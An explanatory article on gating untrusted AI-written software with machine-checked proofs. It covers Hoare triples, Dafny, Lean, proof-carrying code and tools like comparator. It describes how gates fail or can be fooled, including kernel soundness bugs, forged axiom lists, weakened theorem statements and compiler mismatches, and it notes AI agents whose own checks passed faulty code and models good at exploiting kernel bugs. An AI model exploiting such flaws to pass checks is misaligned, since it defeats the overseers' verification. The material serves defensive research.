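# Using untrusted AI to write software: machine-checked proofs for what can be specified, monitoring for the rest

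## Programs, specifications and machine-checked proofs

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, which is a statement in a formal language of what the program must do or must never do. In current practice, another program, called a proof checker, verifies each step mechanically. The method is more than fifty years old, but interest in it has grown with language models, because a model can write both a program and its proof, and the checker's result does not depend on who or what wrote them.

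### Contracts and Hoare triples

The usual notation comes from the British computer scientist Tony Hoare. In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, took a method that Robert Floyd had devised for flowcharts and applied it to the text of programs. He described a piece of program by two assertions, that is, statements about the values of its variables. The precondition must hold before the program runs, and the postcondition must hold when it has finished. Textbooks now write the combination as a Hoare triple:

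{P} C {Q}

In the triple {P} C {Q}, P is the precondition, C the program and Q the postcondition. The triple means that if P is true when C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true at that point. A small example is {x ≥ 0} x := x + 1 {x ≥ 1}, where := gives a variable a new value.

Each kind of program statement has a rule for deriving triples. For an assignment x := e, replacing every x in the postcondition with e gives the precondition. In the example, x ≥ 1 becomes x + 1 ≥ 1, which is the same as x ≥ 0. The triples for two consecutive pieces of program combine into one when the postcondition of the first is the precondition of the second. A proof may also replace a precondition with a stronger one, or a postcondition with a weaker one.

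Loops are harder, because the text of a program does not in general reveal how often a loop will go round. The rule for them rests on a loop invariant, an assertion I that is true before the loop starts and true again after every pass through its body:

if {I ∧ B} C {I}, then {I} while B do C {I ∧ ¬B}

B is the condition for repeating the loop, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". If one pass preserves I, so does any number of passes, and once the loop has stopped, B must be false. Hoare tried the rules on a two-line program that divides by repeated subtraction, and the proof took twelve lines. He conceded that formal proofs are very tedious, but software now does most of that work.

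Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. In the header of a method (Dafny's word for a procedure), a programmer writes the precondition after the keyword `requires` and the postcondition after `ensures`. Together they form the method's contract. According to the official guide to Dafny, the caller must establish the precondition, while the method's implementer may assume it and must establish the postcondition. The verifier ignores the method's body when it checks the calling code, so the caller can rely only on the contract.

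### A worked example: the largest element of a list

The method below returns the largest element of a non-empty list. It is based on *maximum.dfy*, a file from Dafny's test suite that Debian distributes.

```dafny
method Largest(s: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |s| > 0
  ensures m in s
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |s| ==> s[k] <= m
{
  m := s[0];
  var i := 0;
  while i < |s|
    invariant 0 <= i <= |s|
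    invariant m in s
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> s[k] <= m
    decreases |s| - i
  {
    if s[i] > m { m := s[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

In this notation `seq<int>` is a list of integers, `|s|` is the length of `s`, `s[k]` is the element at position k, counting from zero, and `==>` means "implies". The contract requires the input list to have at least one element. The result must be in the list, and no element may exceed it. Only one number can meet both conditions, since two such numbers would each have to be at least as large as the other. The Debian file states this as a lemma, which Dafny proves without help from the author. Without `m in s`, any large enough number would satisfy the contract.

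The loop goes through the list with a counter i and keeps the largest element so far in m. Its invariants are that i stays between 0 and the length of the list, that m is an element of the list, and that m is at least as large as everything before position i. The verifier now has four proof obligations, besides the smaller check that `s[0]` and `s[i]` never reach outside the list.

The invariants must hold when the loop starts, with m equal to `s[0]` and i equal to 0. The precondition guarantees that `s[0]` exists, so m is in the list. No elements come before position 0, so any claim about all of them is true.

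Each pass through the loop must preserve the invariants. Suppose they hold and i < |s|. If `s[i]` is larger than m, the body sets m to `s[i]`, which is in the list and larger than every element before position i, since none of those exceeds the old m. Otherwise m does not change. In both cases m is at least as large as each of the first i + 1 elements, as the invariant requires once i increases by one. The new i is at most |s| because the old i was less than |s|.

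When the loop exits, the invariants must imply the postcondition. At that point i < |s| is false, and the bound on i gives i ≤ |s|, so i equals |s|. "Everything before position i" is therefore the whole list, and both halves of the contract follow.

Last, the loop must end. It does because |s| − i, the quantity named in the `decreases` line, is never negative and shrinks by one with every pass. Hoare's rules did not prove termination. His triples apply only to programs that finish, and this weaker guarantee is now called partial correctness. Dafny also requires a proof of termination, except for loops that the programmer has specially marked, and the stronger result is called total correctness. The original file has no `decreases` line, but according to Debian's *maximum.dfy.expect*, which records the verifier's expected output, Dafny finds the measure by itself and finishes with four items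 verified and no errors.

Now suppose that the author starts from zero, a common habit:

```dafny
  m := 0;      // instead of m := s[0]
  var i := 0;
```

The entry obligation fails because the verifier has to show that 0 is in the list and can assume only that the list is not empty. For the list [−3, −5], the method would return 0, which is not in the list. Deleting the invariant `m in s` does not help, because then nothing at the exit implies that the result is in the list. No choice of invariant can fix this, because the code itself is wrong.

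The same code can be correct under another contract. An exercise from RISC, a research institute at the Johannes Kepler University in Linz, also starts the search at zero, but its precondition is that every entry is zero or more. The invariant still needs to change, because m starts at 0, which may not be in the list, as with [4, 7]. One that works is "m is in the list, or i and m are both 0", since m is always in the list after the first pass.

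Three other slips, each a single edit to the correct method, break the remaining obligations.

| Edit | Obligation that fails | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| The loop stops one position early | Postcondition at exit | Returns 1 for [1, 2] |
| The comparison reads `s[i] < m` | Preservation | Returns 1 for [1, 2] |
| The line `i := i + 1` is missing | Termination | Never returns |

A failed proof obligation does not always mean the code has a bug. Without the invariant that compares m with the earlier elements, Dafny rejects a correct program, because at the loop's exit it can establish only that m is in the list. *Loop Invariants*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Maryland, describes finding the right invariant as the only creative part of such a proof once the contract is fixed. An invariant has to be weak enough to hold at the start and strong enough to yield the postcondition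 at the end, and the notes recommend guessing one, seeing which condition fails, and guessing again.

### Two families of proof tools

Dafny is the same kind of tool as Verus, a verifier for programs in the systems language Rust. In both, the author writes the program, the contract and hints (invariants, termination measures and intermediate assertions). The verifier turns each obligation into a logical formula and passes it to an SMT solver, an automatic tool for formulas about numbers, lists and similar objects. Dafny uses Z3. Roughly, the solver looks for values that make the assumptions true and the conclusion false, and if it proves that none exist, the obligation is met.

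Sometimes the solver can establish neither. No algorithm can decide every formula of this kind, so a solver may run forever or return "unknown", and then the author has to help. In an example from a University of Utah lecture file, a program fills an array with the numbers from −n to n − 1, calls a method that finds the maximum, and asserts that the result is at least n − 1. This follows from the method's contract, which guarantees that the result is at least as large as every element. Z3 still fails to prove it, because it doesn't pick out the one element that matters. The proof succeeds once the author adds an assertion, with no effect on how the program runs, that mentions the last position in the array, 2n − 1.

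In Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), a proof is an explicit object that a user can store, send to someone else and check again. Both systems rest on a correspondence between logic and programming, in which a proposition is a type and a proof of it is an expression, or term, of that type. For example, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A small program at the centre of each system, the kernel, checks a proof by checking that the term has the right type. Most people write tactics rather than writing these terms by hand. Tactics are commands such as "argue by induction" or "simplify", and they build the term piece by piece for the kernel to verify, as the Rocq manual describes.

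In Lean, an author could write the list example as a recursive function and then prove a theorem that, for every non-empty list, the function's result is in the list and no element exceeds it. The proof would use induction on the list, and the induction hypothesis would serve the same purpose as the loop invariant in Dafny.

The work of proving the same program correct differs between languages. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI-written verified code, gives one short algorithm in Dafny, Verus and Lean that searches a sorted list for the first position whose element is at least some target value. In Dafny the proof consists of three invariants and one assertion. The Verus version has six invariants, plus explicit conversions between Rust's machine integers and the mathematical integers of the proof. In Lean the search is a recursive function that takes proofs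 of what it has established so far as extra arguments, and returns its answer with a proof that the answer is right. A short tactic script then extracts the theorem. The typical difficulty in Dafny and Verus is expressing the reasoning in a form that the language and the solver accept (Verus is the stricter of the two), while in Lean it is finding a path through the proof, since a step may lead to a dead end.

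The extra work in Lean and Rocq gives a smaller trusted base, the set of things that must be right for the guarantee to hold. Tactics can be complicated and even buggy without weakening the guarantee, because the kernel rejects any faulty term they produce. Logicians call this separation between producing a proof and checking it the de Bruijn criterion. *What is the kernel?*, an online guide to Lean's internals, adds that the kernel is small enough for outsiders to write their own version and check the same proof independently. Dafny and Verus do not ordinarily produce a proof that a small kernel could recheck. Their users must trust both the translation from program to formulas and the solver, which are large pieces of software where a bug could let a false claim through. This division between the families is not inherent, and Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013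 to combine a small kernel with the automation of SMT solvers.

Both families share some of their trusted base. The specification has to state what people want, the compiler has to translate the program faithfully, and the machine has to execute it as the proof assumes. Hoare wrote in 1969 that if the program, the compiler and the hardware design were all proved correct, only the reliability of the electronics would limit our confidence.

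### Proofs, tests and untrusted models

Most programmers test code on some cases, fix what goes wrong, and after enough successes conclude that it will always work. But the faulty method that starts from zero gives the right answer for every list that contains at least one element of zero or more, so a test suite made up of prices, ages or counts would never expose it. Testing every input is impossible, because there are 2³²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶, lists of ten 32-bit integers. The four obligations cover all of those lists and every longer one.

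Zhao and colleagues point out that a proof requirement is also stricter than a test because it fails a correct program if the author omits an invariant that the verifier needs, even though the program would pass a test. But tests have the advantage of running the compiled program on a real machine, so they can reveal a faulty compiler. An odd test result may also alert someone to a requirement that the specification left out.

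An untrusted model is an AI model whose users assume its output may be wrong or deliberately harmful. The Lean manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may exploit bugs or mislead the user, and it treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs as malicious. People can use an untrusted model with two safeguards. A proof gate admits a program only if a trusted checker accepts a proof that the program meets a fixed specification. A monitor covers whatever no specification captures. It is a person or program that observes running code, or the actions the code is about to take that would change something outside itself, and raises an alarm or blocks them.

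## Why a checked proof can replace trust in the program's author

The idea of a proof gate is older than language models. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed proof-carrying code as a way for the designers of an operating system to let a stranger's code run inside it and be certain that the code is safe. The stranger delivers a program with a formal proof that it obeys the system's rules, and the system checks the proof before running the program.

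### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that decide whether an application should receive each packet arriving from the network. Filters run fastest inside the operating system's kernel (its privileged core, unrelated to the proof-checking kernels of Lean and Rocq), but a faulty or malicious filter there could damage the whole system. Other methods of the time checked a filter's memory accesses while it ran, which slowed it down. A digital signature adds no such delay, but it shows only where the code came from, and anyone with a key can sign an unsafe program.

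The process starts with a safety policy, which the system's designer writes and publishes. Under a policy for packet filters, for example, a filter may read only the packet and a small scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. It may jump only forwards, so it always finishes, and it must not change certain registers (the processor's storage slots). The policy includes a precondition, such as that every packet is at least 64 bytes long. It also fixes the logical rules that a proof may use and a procedure that turns any program into a formula called its safety predicate. If the predicate is true, the program never violates the policy.

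The producer, who may be anyone, writes the program, computes its safety predicate and proves that predicate. The computation works backwards from the last instruction, much like Hoare's rule for assignments. Reading from address a adds the condition rd(a), which means "a is readable", and writing to a adds wr(a), which means "a is writable". A branch adds one condition for each possible outcome.

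In the paper's worked example, the kernel keeps a table in which each user has a tag and, eight bytes further on, a data word. Users may always read both, but they may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. If r is the address of the tag, the precondition is essentially

rd(r) ∧ rd(r + 8) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r + 8))

A user's program adds one to the data word if the tag allows it. To be safe, it needs

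rd(r + 8) ∧ rd(r + 8 − 8) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r + 8))

The expression r + 8 − 8 appears because the program computes the address of the data word and then subtracts 8 to get the address of the tag. Once the proof has shown that r + 8 − 8 equals r, the rest of the predicate follows from the precondition. If the author leaves out the branch that tests the tag, the predicate requires wr(r + 8) whatever the tag is. This does not follow from the precondition, so the unsafe program has no proof, whether its author was careless or malicious.

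When the operating system receives the program, it recomputes the safety predicate from the machine code and checks that the enclosed proof proves exactly that predicate. The checker works by type checking, as in Lean and Rocq, and is about five pages of C. Tampering can't get unsafe code accepted. If someone changes the code, its predicate will very probably change too, and the old proof will no longer prove it. If someone changes both the code and the proof so that the check succeeds, the new code also obeys the policy.

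Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in assembly language and measured them on a 175 MHz workstation. (IP, ARP and TCP are network protocols.)

| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
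| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds when the theorem prover needed no help, which was thousands of times longer than checking it. After a single check, the filters ran at full speed. Filters for the standard Berkeley system, which interprets them and checks each access, were about ten times slower. For the TCP filter, the time saved made up for the time spent on the check after 1,200 packets, or little more than a second of traffic on the network Necula and Lee measured. None of the four filters contains a loop. For a checksum routine with a loop, they had to write the loop invariant by hand, and they named this as the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically.

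### An AI as the producer

Language models can now do much of the work that made proof-carrying code impractical. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed making an AI the producer. They divided the work into four tasks: discovering an algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. People control the specification, with AI assistance, and the AI may do the other three tasks, but it may not write the proof checker. Nobody has to understand the program or its proof, as long as people understand the specification and the checker. Tegmark's later talk, *Provably Safe AI* (2025), called this way of producing software vericoding.

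Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is the only path to controllable advanced AI. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable enough adversary may find it. But this applies only to properties that have no proof, and engineers more often face properties that nobody has proved yet, which may well be true. The argument is a good reason to want proofs against strong adversaries, but it does not show that every other method must fail.

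Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, generalised the pattern beyond software. A guaranteed safe AI system, in their definition, comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world, including what its designers are uncertain about.
- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable, in terms of the world model.
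- The verifier provides a guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. This may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

Without a world model, a specification can only relate a program's inputs to its outputs, but people often care about the effects of those outputs. For packet filters, the world model is the description of the processor together with the precondition. In one of the framework's own examples, an AI translates programs from C to Rust. The specification requires the Rust program to be equivalent to the C program and free of certain classes of vulnerability. The world model consists of constraints on the inputs and a description of what an attacker can do.

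Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. Verifiers range from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read, with tests and automated attacks in between. A machine-checked proof is level 9, which they consider sufficient because people need to understand only the checker. Specifications range from none to a complete encoding of everything people might want. A hand-written rule about one limited property, such as the packet filter policy, is level 3 of 7.

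The guarantee can be no better than the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that bound falls to about 37% after a thousand steps. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can model the world well enough for open-ended tasks, but for ordinary programs the model is mostly a description of a computer.

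### The gate step by step

Applied to software from an untrusted model, the procedure has five steps.

1. People fix the specification and store it where the model cannot change it.
2. The model delivers a program and a proof, which it may produce in any way it likes.
3. The gate combines its own copy of the specification with the delivered program to form the statement "this program meets this specification".
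4. The checker decides whether the proof establishes that statement from the permitted axioms.
5. If it does, the gate releases exactly that program. Otherwise nothing runs.

The third step prevents the model from proving something true but irrelevant, such as 1 + 1 = 2, which it could do if it supplied the statement as well as the proof. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which applies the method to AI agents' tools, therefore requires the gate to form the statement independently of anything the untrusted party wrote. Each accepted proof authorises one tool call with one particular input.

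The model's own assurances are not evidence that its code is correct. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), a project on security software in the Ada/SPARK language, the coding agent proposes code and annotations but does not decide whether they are correct. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote verified checkers for the output of automatic solvers. Every time the project's gates caught a fault, the agent's own checks had already passed. For instance, one agent's parser tests passed but failed to detect three deliberately unsound variants of the parser. The data could not separate honest mistakes from attempts to game the checks, but the gates did not depend on that distinction.

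### Four premises

The case for relying on a gate instead of the author has four premises.

1. The checker accepts only valid proofs.
2. The specification says what people want.
3. The code that runs is the code that the proof is about.
4. Every harmful effect falls under the specification.

Suppose a checker has accepted a proof that a program meets its specification. If the checker accepts only valid proofs, the program as written meets the specification. If the code that runs is the code that was checked, its actual behaviour meets the specification too. And if the specification correctly describes what people want and rules out every harmful effect, that behaviour is acceptable. This argument holds regardless of who wrote the program or what they intended.

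Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, built this indifference into the proof itself. They verified the software layer through which an AI agent acts, and represented the AI as a Dafny method with no body. Dafny then has to allow for every action the method could return, so the result holds for any model, however capable or hostile. Their trusted base includes the policy, Dafny and its compiler, but not the AI, its prompts or its training. Their version of the fourth premise, which they call effect exclusivity, is that every externally visible effect available to the agent passes through the verified interface.

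All four premises have failed in practice:

- The checker accepted an invalid proof. In July 2026 a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, passed both Lean's kernel and an independent checker, as Openwall (2026) reported.
- The specification was wrong. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for verified Lean code, counted 81 flawed entries out of 161.
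- The compiled code differed from its logical definition. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used such a mismatch in one of Lean's string functions to "prove" the theorem.
- The hardware did not behave as the proof assumed. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have compromised formally verified systems in this way.
- A harmful effect fell outside the specification. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a verified compression program that a 156-byte file could crash, because no theorem covered the code that reads archive headers.

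The first premise is hard to establish even for a small checker. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that nobody has a certificate that Lean's current kernel accepts only valid derivations. People can keep the kernel small, recheck proofs independently, and verify the kernel itself in another theory. The fourth premise can fail even without a bug. Necula and Lee's model of the processor leaves out the cache and timing, so a proof based on it does not protect against a program that leaks a secret through its running time.

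If a premise is false, the author's intentions matter again. A hostile author would look for a flaw in the checker that an honest one would hit only by accident. After the Collatz incident, Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, commented that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". The premises therefore have to hold even when a capable adversary is searching for exceptions, which is a much stronger requirement than holding in ordinary use.

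### Why finding a proof is hard and checking it is cheap

A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. With two symbols, there are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of length 100, or about 10³⁰. A checker reads only one of them and tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for Metamath, a particularly simple proof system, that is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the proof's length.

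Splitting the problem makes the search much easier. If the 100-symbol proof consists of two separate 50-symbol proofs, the search covers about 2 × 10¹⁵ strings instead of 10³⁰. Tegmark and Omohundro expect language models to be good at finding such divisions, since programmers already break large programs into parts and have an informal argument for each. A poor guess can't get an invalid proof accepted, because the checker still has to verify the result.

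Linux developers have recently returned to this division of labour. Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel through a mechanism called eBPF, a descendant of the Berkeley packet filters. The kernel's built-in verifier currently has to both find and check the argument that a program is safe. *bpf* (Sun, 2025) proposes changes to Linux that would let the verifier send a formula to a solver outside the kernel when it cannot show that a program is safe. The solver would then return a proof. Such solvers have more than 500,000 lines of code, but nobody needs to trust them, because the kernel would check each proof with about 5,000 lines of code. This checker can process an 8-megabyte proof within three seconds.

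*Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes a prototype in which the untrusted side also supplies loop invariants, so the checker can confirm them without having to find them itself.

Checking a proof takes little computation relative to the proof's length, but the proof can be very long. Necula and Lee warned that a safety proof can in principle be exponentially larger than its program, although this did not happen in their examples. In Dafny and Verus, the difference in effort between finding a proof and checking it is also smaller, because the SMT solver still has to do some searching each time it verifies a program.

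### What a refusal costs

A gate can admit a program that breaks the specification or reject one that meets it. Only the first error lets unsafe code run. No algorithm can find a proof for every safe program, so a gate that never admits an unsafe program has to reject some safe ones.

*Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (2026) follows this rule in a tool that optimises programs in Scratch, a visual programming language. The checker rejects any change it cannot show to be safe. No bug in the 5,352 lines of untrusted optimiser and test code can cause an unsafe change to pass, because the checker recomputes every fact it relies on. An audit did find unsafe changes that had passed, but the fault was in the checker, which had failed to recompute some of those facts.

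Wrongful rejections can be common. Sun tested the proposed Linux changes on 512 programs that the existing verifier had rejected, and 403 of them passed once a solver could supply proofs. Without those proofs, developers had to rewrite such programs by trial and error. Another remedy, suggested by Necula and Lee, is to add run-time checks that make a program easier to prove safe but slow it down somewhat. An untrusted model can always waste people's time by delivering nothing that passes. Allowing it unlimited attempts would also give it more chances to find a flaw in the checker.

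Refusing to run a program is harmless only if it is safe for the program not to run. That is true of a new packet filter, but rejecting an urgent security fix leaves the old vulnerability in place. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly point out that switching off a self-driving car's controller in traffic would be dangerous. They recommend a trustworthy backup system that can bring the car to a safe state.

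## What a proof gate must check besides the proof

A Lean file can compile without proving what its author claims. *AXLE* (2026), a paper on cloud tools for checking Lean proofs, explains that any Lean file can define its own notation, tactics and axioms, which gives an untrusted model many ways to produce something that only looks like the right theorem. A gate therefore has to check several things besides the proof, and it also relies on parts it can't check, called its trusted base.

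| Part of the trusted base | Lean gate | Dafny or Verus gate |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The theorem's statement and every definition it uses | The contracts and every function and type they mention |
| Assumptions | Lean's three standard axioms | Whatever the gate's owner allows the code to assume |
| Proof checking | Lean's logic and at least one kernel | The translation into formulas and the SMT solver |
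| The gate's own tools | Statement comparison, export, sandbox | Build scripts, sandbox |
| Running the program | Lean's compiler and runtime | Dafny's compiler and that of its target language, or the Rust compiler for Verus |
| Machine | Operating system and hardware | Operating system and hardware |

Mathematician Kevin Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026) sets out four questions to ask about any Lean project, particularly an AI-generated one: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's official kernel. Its example is the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, many of them with Lean code.

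### Whether the statement is the right one

Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepts as a well-formed statement. It claims that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3,

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

The real theorem is about positive numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 is a counterexample to the Lean statement. This mistake is fairly harmless in a gate, because a false statement has no proof and the gate would reject every submission. A statement that is true but easier than the intended one is more dangerous, because an untrusted model can prove it and pass.

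Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main results, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with checked Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

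An expert can spot the error in the Fermat example by reading two lines, but other statements rest on thousands of lines of definitions. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, whose definitions human experts have checked. For the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has proved in Lean, the essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines of an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all, and he considers the proof's existence the best evidence that they are right. That is reasonable for a classification, since a wrong definition would probably leave some group off the list and make the theorem false. A proof is much weaker evidence that a program's specification is right, because a missing condition usually makes the proof easier.

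Lean can help compare two formal statements. *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a study of how faithfully models translate mathematics into Lean, examined 54 statements that compiled but that human reviewers had rejected. Lean proved four of them equivalent to versions the reviewers had accepted. In another case, the model had ignored the orientation of an angle, which made the statement false outside the range from 0 to π. A proof of equivalence shows that two formal statements are true under the same conditions, but someone still has to judge whether either expresses the original sentence.

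This is why the gate's owner fixes and reviews the statement before the untrusted model starts work. In Lean, the owner's copy is called the challenge. It is a file of theorem statements with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, in place of each proof. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) used such files for a benchmark of 68 open problems. They generated 18 of the formal statements automatically, and Bloom, a mathematician who curates a website of Erdős's problems, reviewed each one.

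For software, the challenge also needs a place for the program, which can be a definition that the model must fill in. The gate can check the definition's name and type, but only the theorems restrict what it does. The documentation on the *Comparator* page of Reservoir, Lean's package index, gives the example of a challenge that requires a number greater than 37, where 38 is a valid answer. If the owner wanted a particular number, the owner should have specified it in the theorem. The documentation recommends an additional review, possibly by a person, of every definition that a submission fills in.

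### Compiling in a sandbox

Compiling a Lean file runs code from that file, because tactics are programs and authors can write their own. Malicious code could delete files, change the checking tools or tamper with the result. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to the rest of the machine. His computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it.

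Adamczewski and Bloom's gate uses two separate containers, neither with network access. The model works in the first and may change anything there, including its copies of Lean and Mathlib. Only the source text of its submission leaves that container, and the second container checks it with a clean copy of Lean, so nothing the model did to its own tools can affect the result. The second container compiles the submission in a further sandbox that can write to very few places, and computes the verdict outside that sandbox.

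A successful build also depends on the version of Lean. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a check, based on Buzzard's questions, of the 26 Lean files behind a website written by a language model. Two unchanged files no longer compiled under the latest release. Both were repaired without altering any statement. The check also found thirteen sentences on the site that claimed more than the files proved, which no compiler could have detected.

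### Listing the assumptions

The editor shows double blue check marks next to a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. According to the Lean manual, these marks appear even if the proof relies on an unproved lemma. To find such gaps, a gate lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. Lean treats `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, as an axiom, so the list includes it along with any fact the author has declared true without proof.

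Ordinary Lean proofs need at most three axioms. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal when a type is divided into classes, and `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that is not empty. A gate normally permits these three and rejects proofs that use any others. Dafny and Verus also let code assume facts without proof, for example with `assume` statements, and a gate for those languages has to reject such assumptions in submitted code or send them to a person for review.

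The audit must not rely on anything the submission can influence. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026), a project that checks theorems about control systems in Lean, at first took the axiom list from the build log. AI agents instructed to attack the system showed that a submission could forge this list, and the audit accepted a "proof" of a contradiction. A separate program now examines the dependencies directly, and a permanent test checks that the audit rejects an added false axiom. The new program still calls one of Lean's own functions for collecting axioms. Rute (2025) argued on Lean's discussion forum that a checker for adversarial proofs should not depend on that function, because it belongs to the user interface and may have bugs.

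The audit also shows when a proof depends on the compiler. To save time, Lean can run a calculation as compiled code and accept the result as an axiom, a method called native evaluation. If the compiled code and the logical definition disagree, Lean can accept a proof of a false statement. Trail of Bits used such a mismatch, which its researchers found with the help of GPT-5.6, to produce a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The mismatch affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. It was not a bug in the kernel, and a gate that permits only the three standard axioms would have rejected the proof.

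### Replaying the proof with comparator

The kernel normally checks each theorem during compilation, but Lean code can insert theorems that skip this check. A gate can defend against this by sending the whole compiled submission through the kernel again. Lean's tool for this, lean4checker, confirms that the stored proofs are valid, but *OEIS Open* (2026), another benchmark of open conjectures, points out that it does not confirm that any of them proves the target statement. SafeVerify and comparator check both. The Lean developers maintain comparator and recommend it for any proof that may be malicious.

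Comparator works as follows:

1. It compiles the trusted challenge in a sandbox and exports the result as plain data.
2. It does the same with the untrusted submission.
3. It checks that the theorem statements match exactly, along with every definition they use. A submission therefore cannot change a statement's meaning by redefining one of its terms.
4. It checks that the proofs use only the permitted axioms.
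5. It replays the exported submission through the kernel and, in its strictest mode, through several kernels by different authors.

Comparator exports the data because Lean's compiled files go straight into memory, where a specially crafted file could attack the program that reads it.

Full replay is slow for large projects. *AXLE*'s checker compares statements and axioms but skips the replay, which makes it much faster. *AXLE* acknowledges that this gives no protection against code that inserts unchecked theorems, but says this is rarely a problem with typical AI-generated proofs. The faster check may be good enough for training a model or searching for proofs, where someone can recheck the final result. A gate that controls whether software may run needs the full replay, because it must work even when the author is hostile.

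Even with comparator, the gate's owner must trust Lean's logic, comparator itself, and the sandbox, and assume that no single bug affects all the kernels.

### The kernel bug of July 2026

In the Collatz incident, the kernel itself failed. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, the proposition from which every other statement follows, and reported the bug. The developers had a fix within an hour, according to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

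The error was in the kernel's code for nested inductive types, not in Lean's logic. An inductive type is a data type that a user defines by listing the ways to build its values. It is nested if its definition uses the new type inside another one, as with a tree whose nodes each hold a list of trees. To process such a definition, the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary type. This step dropped certain parameters, so the kernel never checked them.

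Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the faulty definition, but an author can bypass it and send definitions directly to the kernel. Some users suggested removing that ability. De Moura disagreed because an attacker could also write compiled files by hand, so the kernel has to reject bad input wherever it comes from.

Comparator did not stop the attack, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) release notes acknowledge. The Collatz bug still worked after the export because the kernel mishandled the exported data. Patrick Hulin had found a less serious kernel bug earlier that month with GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug required malicious code to run in the same process as the kernel. Comparator keeps the two apart and was not affected, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) release notes.

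The independent checker that also accepted the "disproof" was nanoda, a kernel written in Rust. Nanoda made the check that the official kernel lacked, but it had an unrelated bug, and the Collatz file exploited both flaws. Nanoda's developer had fixed that bug about a week earlier, so only an outdated version accepted the file. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the nanoda bug report. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types was ported from the official code. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) had presented it as the first complete alternative to the official checker, but a separate checker gives little protection where it copies the original's logic.

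Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, was more sceptical of independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case where one had detected an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He would rather have a smaller kernel. Lean builds inductive types into its kernel, whereas Isabelle uses code outside the kernel to derive them, and recursive functions, from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in that code cannot produce a contradiction.

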